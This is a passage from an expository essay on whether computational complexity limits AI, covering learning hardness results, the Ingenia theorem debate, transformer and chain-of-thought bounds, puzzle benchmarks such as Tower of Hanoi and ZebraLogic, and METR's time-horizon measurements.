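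Learning also can't get round a lower bound that covers every algorithm, because a trained network is an algorithm whose weights are part of the program. The bound holds however the program was produced. Some bounds even cover a network trained for a single input size. For example, Stockmeyer and Meyer's bound for WS1S sentences applies to a circuit however much training went into its design. For NP-hard problems, the evidence is conditional. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if polynomial-size circuits could solve such a problem at every input size, an infinite series of complexity classes above NP would collapse into one of its lowest members. Most researchers believe these classes are all different.

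A learned program can still be fast on the instances that arise in practice and wrong or slow on the rest. A system that can check its own answers could reach perfect accuracy by brute force, so Achille and Soatto would judge it by its successes per unit of time rather than its accuracy.

### Fitting a very small network

Perhaps learning only moves the exponential computation into training. An early theorem about a network with just three units seems to support this.

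A *threshold unit* multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit can't detect whether exactly one of two switches is up. If up is 1 and down is 0, the unit would need b ≤ 0 for both down, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for one up, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for both up. Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which contradicts the sum of the other two, w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Three units can detect it if two of them feed their outputs into the third.

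Training a neural network on examples with yes-or-no labels raises the problem of deciding whether any weights classify them all correctly. For a single unit, a linear program finds such weights in polynomial time if they exist. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that the problem is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units and an output unit.

Suppose the output unit outputs "yes" exactly when both hidden units do. Then both hidden units must output "yes" on each "yes" example, and at least one must output "no" on each "no" example. If we knew which unit rejects each "no" example, we could find the weights with two linear programs. The search is for this division of the "no" examples between the units, and 100 examples can be divided in 2^100 ways. The problem is hard unless P = NP, but this follows from Blum and Rivest's reduction, not from the size of the search space.

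Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) emphasise in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that the theorem is a worst-case statement. They take it to show only that the existence of good weights is no reason to expect training to find them. The theorem also fixes the network at the smallest interesting size and requires a perfect fit, whereas engineers use far larger networks and tolerate errors. If a network can have one hidden unit for each "yes" example, fitting the data requires no search, because each unit can recognise its own example and ignore every other input.

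But such a network has only memorised its examples and would be useless on new ones. Learning means predicting cases that weren't in the data, and there are hardness results for that too. Suppose a short program encrypts its input with a secret 128-bit key and outputs one bit of the result. If the cipher is secure, no feasible learner can predict that bit for new inputs noticeably better than by tossing a coin, because doing so would break the cipher. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant developed this idea into theorems in 1989. The theorems apply to networks of any size and to every other learning method, but they concern functions designed to be unpredictable.

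### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that human behaviour is also infeasible to learn. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. Ingenia has ideal conditions: error-free data, as many examples as there is time to collect, and any learning method, existing or future. They call the task *AI-by-Learning* and define it as follows.

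- A situation s is a string of n bits. A behaviour is a member of a finite set B, and in situation s people may show any behaviour from a smaller set B_s.
- Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and has room for a program of at most K bits.
- The task is to find a program A of that size which, in a random situation, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

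The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess is human-like. The program has to beat this probability by only ε(n), and Ingenia has to find such a program with a probability of only δ(n). Both quantities may be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some power of 1/n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like, so guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and both quantities are 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time is good enough, and only one attempt in 10,000 has to produce such a program.

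The proof compares this task with a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Its input is a size limit k and examples that pair n-bit strings with "yes" or "no". The problem is to decide whether an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that size does better than a coin toss by more than a minute amount. One of the two is promised to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

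The reduction then takes four steps.

1. Suppose Ingenia had a learning method that solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, with K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the best program. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 500 attempts all fail with a probability of less than 1 per cent.
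4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

This procedure would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. So Ingenia's method doesn't exist unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The result is a conditional lower bound, although van Rooij and colleagues present it simply as a proof of intractability.

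They conclude from it that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They argue that building separate parts of the mind and joining them would not help, because that would also be a fast way to build the whole, which they claim is impossible. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, and they do not deny that a human-like program exists. They claim only that nobody can find it in a feasible time.

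### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is step 2, because its examples come from an artificial puzzle, while Ingenia's method has to work on data about people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. If Ingenia's method must work for all of those distributions, the theorem is correct, but it means that no method can learn every efficient function from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

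The proof uses no facts about people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with something else without changing the mathematics. Guerzhoy substitutes the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks had learned to do by 2012. It would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture is darker than average grey.

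Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability instance hard because the general problem is NP-complete. The instance might have only two variables in each condition, and fast algorithms solve all instances of that kind. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their theorem a lower bound on the real task because Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. The data are easier to work with, but the reduction also requires Ingenia's method to handle distributions that no real engineer will face. Unless someone shows that this requirement doesn't make the task harder, the theorem isn't a lower bound on the real task.

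Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to a better proof. It would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. A method whose bias suits human behaviour could learn it even if a blind search for the right program would take impractically long.

A more promising way to repair the argument is to note that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so human data would contain some of the unlearnable functions. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and that the task may become easy if the data include their written working. If the data leave out both the working and the key, the task is impossible, but a person without the key couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so failing at it would hardly make a machine less human-like.

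The formal standard of success causes another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, who write that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard. If the situation is the text written so far and the behaviour is the next word, a random guess among tens of thousands of words is almost never right. Language models, however, predict the next word far better than that, and they improve as they see more of the preceding text. This doesn't make them human-like in any ordinary sense, but it suggests that written language, at least, is not one of the distributions on which every feasible learner can do no better than guess.

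Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees, and does not claim to have shown that it is learnable. But van Rooij and colleagues also predicted how AI systems would perform, and the theorem can't support those predictions.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the same year, repeats that machine learning can't feasibly scale up to human cognition and predicts that the sun will die out before that happens. The article doesn't answer the objection about D.

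Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from physics. Natural processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept such an unlikely event. The argument has a gap, because the general problem could be intractable even if the particular case that arose in evolution was easy. This is also the main objection to the Ingenia theorem.

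### A fixed amount of computation per token

*Hallucination Stations* (2025), by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, argues for a limit on language models based on how they run, not how they learn. These models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a series of tokens through a fixed number of layers. At every position, each layer gathers information from earlier positions, a step called *attention*, and then does a small calculation for that position alone. The last layer produces one new token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

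The computation for each token therefore depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. For prompts of equal length, a model does as much computation per token when asked to add two numbers as when asked to factor one. Since attention compares pairs of positions, the computation for a prompt grows roughly as the square of its length. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some tasks need more than quadratic time. The Sikkas conclude that a language model must fail on such tasks and can't reliably check other systems' answers to them.

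This is correct for a model that must answer in a single token. But one of the examples, matrix multiplication, doesn't fit the argument. The school method for two matrices with m rows and m columns takes m³ multiplications, which is a million when m is 100. The prompt then contains 20,000 numbers, and attention compares about 200 million pairs of them in each layer. The school method is cubic in the number of rows, but not in the length of the prompt.

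Checking that a delivery round is the shortest possible is a better example, because nobody knows a fast method that always works. That difficulty would affect every other kind of checker too, so it comes from the problem and isn't specific to transformers.

A more important limit is the number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a model with a hundred layers performs only about a hundred steps in sequence, however long the prompt. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to *TC⁰*, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, some of which can count their inputs. TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting. Most researchers believe it leaves out many problems in P that seem to need a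 long series of steps, but nobody has proved this.

### Writing down the steps

Some models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Such a model runs once for every token it writes, and each run can use the results of all the earlier ones, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain. The Sikkas expect the limit to remain for these models, because a single step might need more computation than one run provides, and because models can't write enough tokens for many tasks.

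Their first reason doesn't hold in general. Any computation breaks down into simple steps, such as reading a symbol, changing it and moving to the next. A transformer can perform one of these steps in a single pass. With a polynomially long chain of thought, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P, but no others, because polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, take polynomial time in total. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, start from this result and study how long the chain has to be.

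*Parity* is the question of whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. For 101101, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even", one step per bit, and the last word is the answer. Amiri and colleagues showed that no chain that solves parity can be much shorter for transformers in which each attention unit looks at only one position at a time. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which surveys the few known results of this kind, multiplication and finding the median also need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Deciding whether there is a route from one point to another in a loop-free network of one-way roads takes on the order of |E| log |V| steps, for |E| roads and |V| points. That is about the length of the list of roads if the points are named in binary.

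Real models spread their attention over many positions, so these bounds don't apply to them directly. Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so a suitable network might compute them without writing intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues note that in experiments, transformers seem to need those steps anyway. As in Blum and Rivest's work, a network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find.

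The content of the steps matters too. Achille and Soatto mention an experiment in which a model still reached the right answer when it wrote only dots, but *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that this can't work for every task. Each task has a ceiling on the accuracy a transformer can reach without using the content of its chain, however it is trained. Dots give the network more positions to work in, which helps when parts of a task can be done in parallel, but they don't let one step build on another.

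The paper tests this on tasks that resemble following a series of card shuffles. Five cards have 120 possible orders, and each shuffle rearranges the result of the one before. Small transformers that wrote out a chain of steps got every answer right at every length tested. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance. The paper also proves that a chain which lifts accuracy above the ceiling must contain a series of dependent steps that grows with the input, so no shallow network could write an adequate substitute all at once.

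These requirements are modest, since a model can usually write a chain as long as the input. The old argument concerns problems that would need a far longer chain. If a model writes T tokens about an input of n symbols, its total work grows roughly as (n + T)². A task that takes 2^n steps therefore needs a chain of at least about 2^(n/2) tokens.

| Problem | Length of the chain | What the bound depends on |
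|---|---|---|
| Parity, median or multiplication | Proportional to n | Attention to one position at a time |
| Following one-way roads | About \|E\| log \|V\| | Attention to one position at a time |
| Who wins in n-by-n chess | More than any power of n | No conjecture |
| Shortest delivery round | More than any power of n | P ≠ NP |

The last two rows hold for any fixed-size transformer, and they support the Sikkas' second reason. For some tasks, no realistic number of tokens is enough.

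### Handing the search to a program

A language model can search by writing a program, running it and reading the output, instead of doing the whole search in words. The Sikkas mention combining models with more rigorous systems as a way to reduce the limitations they describe.

Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, goes further and argues that such a combination is necessary. The thesis compares neural networks to fast, intuitive thinking and symbolic programs to slow, explicit reasoning. It opens with the example of an assistant that adds up restaurant bills and returns 6 + 58 = 66. A calculator would prevent this error, but the results on written steps weaken the claim that explicit reasoning needs a separate component, because a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm itself.

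The practical reason to use tools is speed. A model that worked through the 1962 algorithm for a twenty-place delivery round, writing one step per token at 100 tokens a second, would need 49 days. If it instead wrote the algorithm as a short program, an ordinary computer would run it in less than half a second. The program's running time would still grow exponentially, so for much larger rounds the model would have to recall or discover a better method, such as the one Concorde uses.

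## How do current AI systems fare as problems grow?

A language model can fail on a large problem because it makes a slip somewhere in a long answer, or because there are too many possibilities to search. Both kinds of failure produce similar graphs of accuracy against problem size. But only search failures are relevant to the old argument about exponential growth in computation, because slips also ruin long answers to problems that need no search.

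### A long answer without a search

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search. The shortest solution grows exponentially with the number of discs, from 255 moves for eight to over a million for twenty. But a simple rule gives every move: move the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat.

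Models that have to write out the whole solution still fail on quite small problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Newer models have since replaced all six.

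Even a very accurate model would seem to collapse suddenly on the Tower of Hanoi. If it gets one move in 300 wrong, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of getting them all right.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 90% |
| 6 | 63 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 65% |
| 8 | 255 | 43% |
| 9 | 511 | 18% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3% |

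Utsho and colleagues expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually, and took a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. The table shows that a constant rate of small errors also produces a sudden collapse, so a collapse is weak evidence of pattern matching.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. The discs had random labels, so the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the curve the paper predicts from small random errors building up.

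If slips are the problem, checking each move should help a lot. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right has a 0.003 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs. If five copies vote on every move and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 99 per cent, for only five times the computation. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve the puzzle with twenty discs. A program gave a small language model the rule and the current position, asked for one move, and repeated the question until one answer was clearly ahead. The model made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

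Voting doesn't help when every copy makes the same mistake. When the work is split into single moves, a model that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier move was wrong. *LEAD* (2026) calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

### The Illusion of Thinking

The debate about such tests began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that use a chain of thought on the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld and two other puzzles:

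- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must change sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each size. Beyond a certain size, their accuracy fell to almost zero. The last column below gives the maximum number of positions a program would have to examine.

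| Puzzle | Size at the collapse | Moves needed | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | 3 pairs | 11 | At most 128 |
| Checker jumping | 4 of each colour | 24 | 630 |
| Tower of Hanoi | About 8 discs | 255 | 6,561 |
| Blocksworld | 30 blocks | Dozens | About 10^35 |

A simple program could examine every position in the first three rows in a fraction of a second. The models failed earliest where there was least to search, so the size of the search space can't have been the main cause of their failures. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of river crossing in training. The 2026 tests also suggest that search size wasn't the main cause. All six models that Utsho and colleagues tested failed the hardest level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, although even two 100-litre jugs have only 10,201 combinations of whole litres.

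Shojaee and colleagues reported two findings that random slips don't easily explain. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disc tower but went wrong within 50 on a twelve-disc one. If it had made slips at a constant rate, the number of discs would not have affected how far it got before its first error.

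The researchers also gave the models a method for solving two of the puzzles, but this hardly helped. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out steps rather than finding them. The evidence is much weaker for checker jumping, because the method there was to try every possible move and undo those that led nowhere, so a model that followed it would still have had to search.

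### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that the Apple team had wrongly counted attempts at unsolvable river crossing puzzles as failures. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The team dropped these cases from a revised version of its paper and replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

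Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens they could write are enough for twelve discs but not thirteen. The Apple team removed the larger towers too. But a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,500 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse at that size. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the typical eight-disc attempt went wrong after about 40 of the 255 moves.

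Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, instead of the 32,767 moves. Most got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. But it matters a great deal for what a machine can achieve, because a system that can run the program never has to work out the moves itself. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded such tools because they wanted to study the models' reasoning.

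*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, mostly sides with Apple. It concedes that many people also get the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi wrong, but adds that we invented computers because of such limits.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a group in Spain, repeated the Hanoi and river-crossing tests. The Decoder says the results support Apple's observations but not its interpretation. Even when the models could solve the tower a few moves at a time, they still had trouble at around eight discs. But when the group used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. This is possible because, with a boat that holds four, the same short pattern of trips works for any number of pairs. A larger puzzle can therefore be easier than a smaller one if its solution is more regular.

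### Logic puzzles that need a search

Logic-grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles, are a better test of search. Each house in a row has an owner, a pet, a drink and so on, and the solver must work out who has what from clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the cat". With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, or about 25 billion for five of each. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,000 such puzzles and notes that the general problem is NP-complete.

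By 2026 a small language model with an exact solver could solve nearly all of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, had language models translate each clue into a formal condition and then call the solver. If the solver found no arrangement, or more than one, the model revised its translation. With Devstral Small 2, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, this method solved 97.9 per cent of the puzzles. The highest score for a model working alone on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7 per cent, by o3-mini. That model dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard is little evidence of what later models can do unaided.

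The table compares this result with those of Lin and colleagues. In rows that allow several answers, a puzzle counts as solved if any of them was right.

| System | Under 10^3 arrangements | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, 32 answers | 98.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% | 2.5% |
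| GPT-4o, 128 answers | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| Devstral Small 2 with a solver | 97.5% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Every model that worked alone became much less accurate as the puzzles grew, while accuracy with the solver hardly changed. Lin and colleagues call the decline the "curse of complexity" and found that making a model larger did little to reduce it.

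Skaisgiris and colleagues then made 400 harder puzzles, with up to 10^46 arrangements. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved 85 per cent of them with the solver. Without it, the model solved none, because every attempt hit the limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. It might have finished some with a higher limit.

The language models took only about ten times as long on the largest puzzles as on the smallest. Translating clues, like writing out the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, takes longer for a larger puzzle but involves no search. In both tasks, a model can also slip at any step. If a puzzle has 40 clues and a model translates each correctly 99 per cent of the time, it gets them all right only about two thirds of the time. This may be why gpt-oss-20b with the solver got 94 per cent of puzzles with fewer than 10^30 arrangements right, but only 71 per cent of the larger ones.

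The puzzles that people generate, like industrial satisfiability formulas, are far easier than the worst case, and their size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. They found that most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than about 20 of these conflicts. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) uses puzzles with about as many arrangements as the originals but substantially more conflicts.

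### What more computation buys

*Test-time computing* is the computation a system uses to answer a question, rather than to train. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the system try again. If a model solves a puzzle with probability q on each attempt, it needs about 1/q attempts on average. If q falls by a constant factor with each increase in the puzzle's size, the number of attempts grows exponentially.

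On puzzles with between a million and ten billion arrangements, going from 32 answers to 128 raised GPT-4o's success rate from 28 to 49 per cent. Accuracy often rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing. If that held here, each further gain of 21 points would require four times as many answers, so reaching 91 per cent would take about 2,000.

The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. For the smallest puzzles it had already flattened, and the same fourfold increase added only 1.3 points. For the largest it had barely begun to rise, and the increase added 4.5 points. The full curve is S-shaped and sits further to the right for larger puzzles. If each extra unit of size shifts the curve by the same distance on a logarithmic scale, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially.

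These figures also depend on having a way to recognise the right answer. For a logic puzzle, a program can do this by checking each answer against the clues. When Lin and colleagues instead took the most common answer, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 31.7 per cent to 38.0 per cent with 32 answers, and did not improve further with 128.

One long chain of thought can be more effective than many separate attempts, because the model can build on what it has already ruled out. The o1 models wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o, and o1 solved 42.5 per cent of the largest puzzles, while GPT-4o solved only 7 per cent even with 128 attempts. They are different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to longer reasoning. An early version, o1-preview, used about 400 reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but the total levelled off once there were more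 than about 30.

The returns on realistic research can also diminish quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which six AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. People had put in roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The evaluation organisation METR calculated the budget at which each agent would achieve the same improvement as people, which was at most $3,300. Above that budget, people would achieve more for the same money, although the figure for human labour is very uncertain.

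But even when spending more on one model barely raises its score, a later model may still do much better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, at a cost of about $10,000, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

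### Tasks measured in human hours

Puzzles let researchers control problem size exactly, but few jobs involve solving them. METR instead measures the size of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. It runs each AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's success to the time a person needs. The *50 per cent horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

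Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how this has grown:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon graph in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It introduced much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original graph as four months, which is an eightfold increase per year.

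The graph is compatible with the old argument, which predicts that a faster machine adds only a fixed amount to the problem size it can handle. This is because the graph measures human time, not problem size. If a person also needs 2^n minutes for a problem of size n, a horizon that doubles every four months means that n rises by one every four months. But the graph doesn't show that the work these tasks require grows exponentially with their size.

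The time horizons are rough estimates. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence for an upper limit. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

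The tasks also differ from most jobs. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them and that none involves working with others. The models do much worse when success depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, the models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

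Half the time isn't good enough for most work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured by human time. Its success rate then halves with every horizon h, like the amount of a radioactive substance, so for a task of length t it is

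S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting S to 0.99 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145h. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

Later data don't fit this model well. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 per cent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 per cent, though it later revised these figures. From the 50 per cent figure, Ord's formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. Ord later accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate probably falls during a task rather than staying constant. Agents therefore do better than the formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

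The correction makes high reliability look even further away. On a curve drawn through METR's two estimates with a falling failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 13 minutes under Ord's formula. Neither number is a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method.

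METR's data suggest that the rate falls because some tasks suit an agent better than others. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only one task in 64 would have had six successes in a row, and the same share six failures. So most of the variation came from differences between tasks rather than luck. An agent that is still doing well after an hour is probably on a task that suits it, so its chance of failing in the next minute is lower.

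This also limits how much retrying helps. Ten independent attempts with a 50 per cent chance each would almost always include a success, but no number of retries is likely to help much with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. Random slips can't explain those failures. The search may have been too large, or the model may have lacked some knowledge or skill. METR's tasks differ in subject as well as length, so the results can't show which cause was responsible. Finding out would require software tasks that differ only in size, as the puzzles do, tested with and without a check on each step.

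## What do AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 do to the argument?

Rabin made the argument about theorem provers in 1974, so finding proofs is a natural test of it. It is also a cleaner test than METR's software tasks, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is hard by any ordinary standard. In 2024 two philosophers restated Rabin's argument for present-day AI. By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

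### Dean and Naibo's argument

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, treat the search for proofs as a single problem with infinitely many instances. They fix a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, such as those of set theory, and a system of logical rules. Each instance is a sentence, and the problem is to decide whether it follows from the axioms. Their argument has three premises:

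1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of this decision problem accurately measures how difficult that is.
2. The complexity is very high.
3. If a problem's complexity is that high, no computer we can build will decide arbitrary instances of it in practice.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Theorems support Premise 2. No algorithm can decide which sentences have proofs in set theory, or in any consistent system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic. The problem is still hard in weaker languages, as Fischer and Rabin showed for Presburger arithmetic. Even for formulas built only from "and", "or" and "not", deciding which ones are provable is as hard as showing that a satisfiability instance has no solution.

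Dean and Naibo consider the objection that mathematicians write informal proofs, which are easier to produce than formal ones. They reply that having the idea for a proof is usually much harder than filling in its details, so the difference doesn't matter much.

Dean and Naibo took another objection more seriously: mathematicians don't ask arbitrary questions. A general problem can have easy special cases. For example, the Lucas–Lehmer test makes it much easier to find out whether a number is prime if it has the form 2^m − 1. The questions that interest mathematicians might also be easier than most, or harder. Dean and Naibo had no theory of this, but they would doubt their argument's relevance if automated methods had settled a longstanding open question or seemed about to. Such evidence would be "highly germane", they wrote, but they knew of no high-profile case.

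### Proofs by brute force

Computers had already settled some less famous questions. According to Dean and Naibo, these successes don't count against the argument because they were brute-force searches and because the statements had the simple logical form "there is a number with a certain property", where a computer can check the property for any given number. If such a statement is true, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it.

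One of their examples is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether there is an n such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to n red or blue, some triple is all one colour.

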